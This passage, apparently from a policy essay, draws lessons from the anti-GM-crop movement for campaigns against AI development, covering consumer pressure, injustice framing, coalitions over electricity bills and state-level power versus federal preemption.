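According to the study, consumer-style campaigns probably wouldn't stop AI developers, because they care less about short-term profit than seed companies did. That still looks right, but the study didn't cover data centres. It also recommended that campaigners talk about injustice, because careful arguments about risk don't mobilise people. The British finding about tech billionaires and the success of American campaigns about electricity bills both support this advice. But people who join a campaign over their bills haven't agreed to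 anything about loss of control, and they may leave once the bills come down.

According to the study, decentralisation helped the campaigners against GM crops because they could win one European country at a time. American states and counties have some of the same power over AI, which is one reason the fight over preemption matters. If Congress or the courts took that power away, opponents of AI would have to win in Washington, which the GM campaigners never did.
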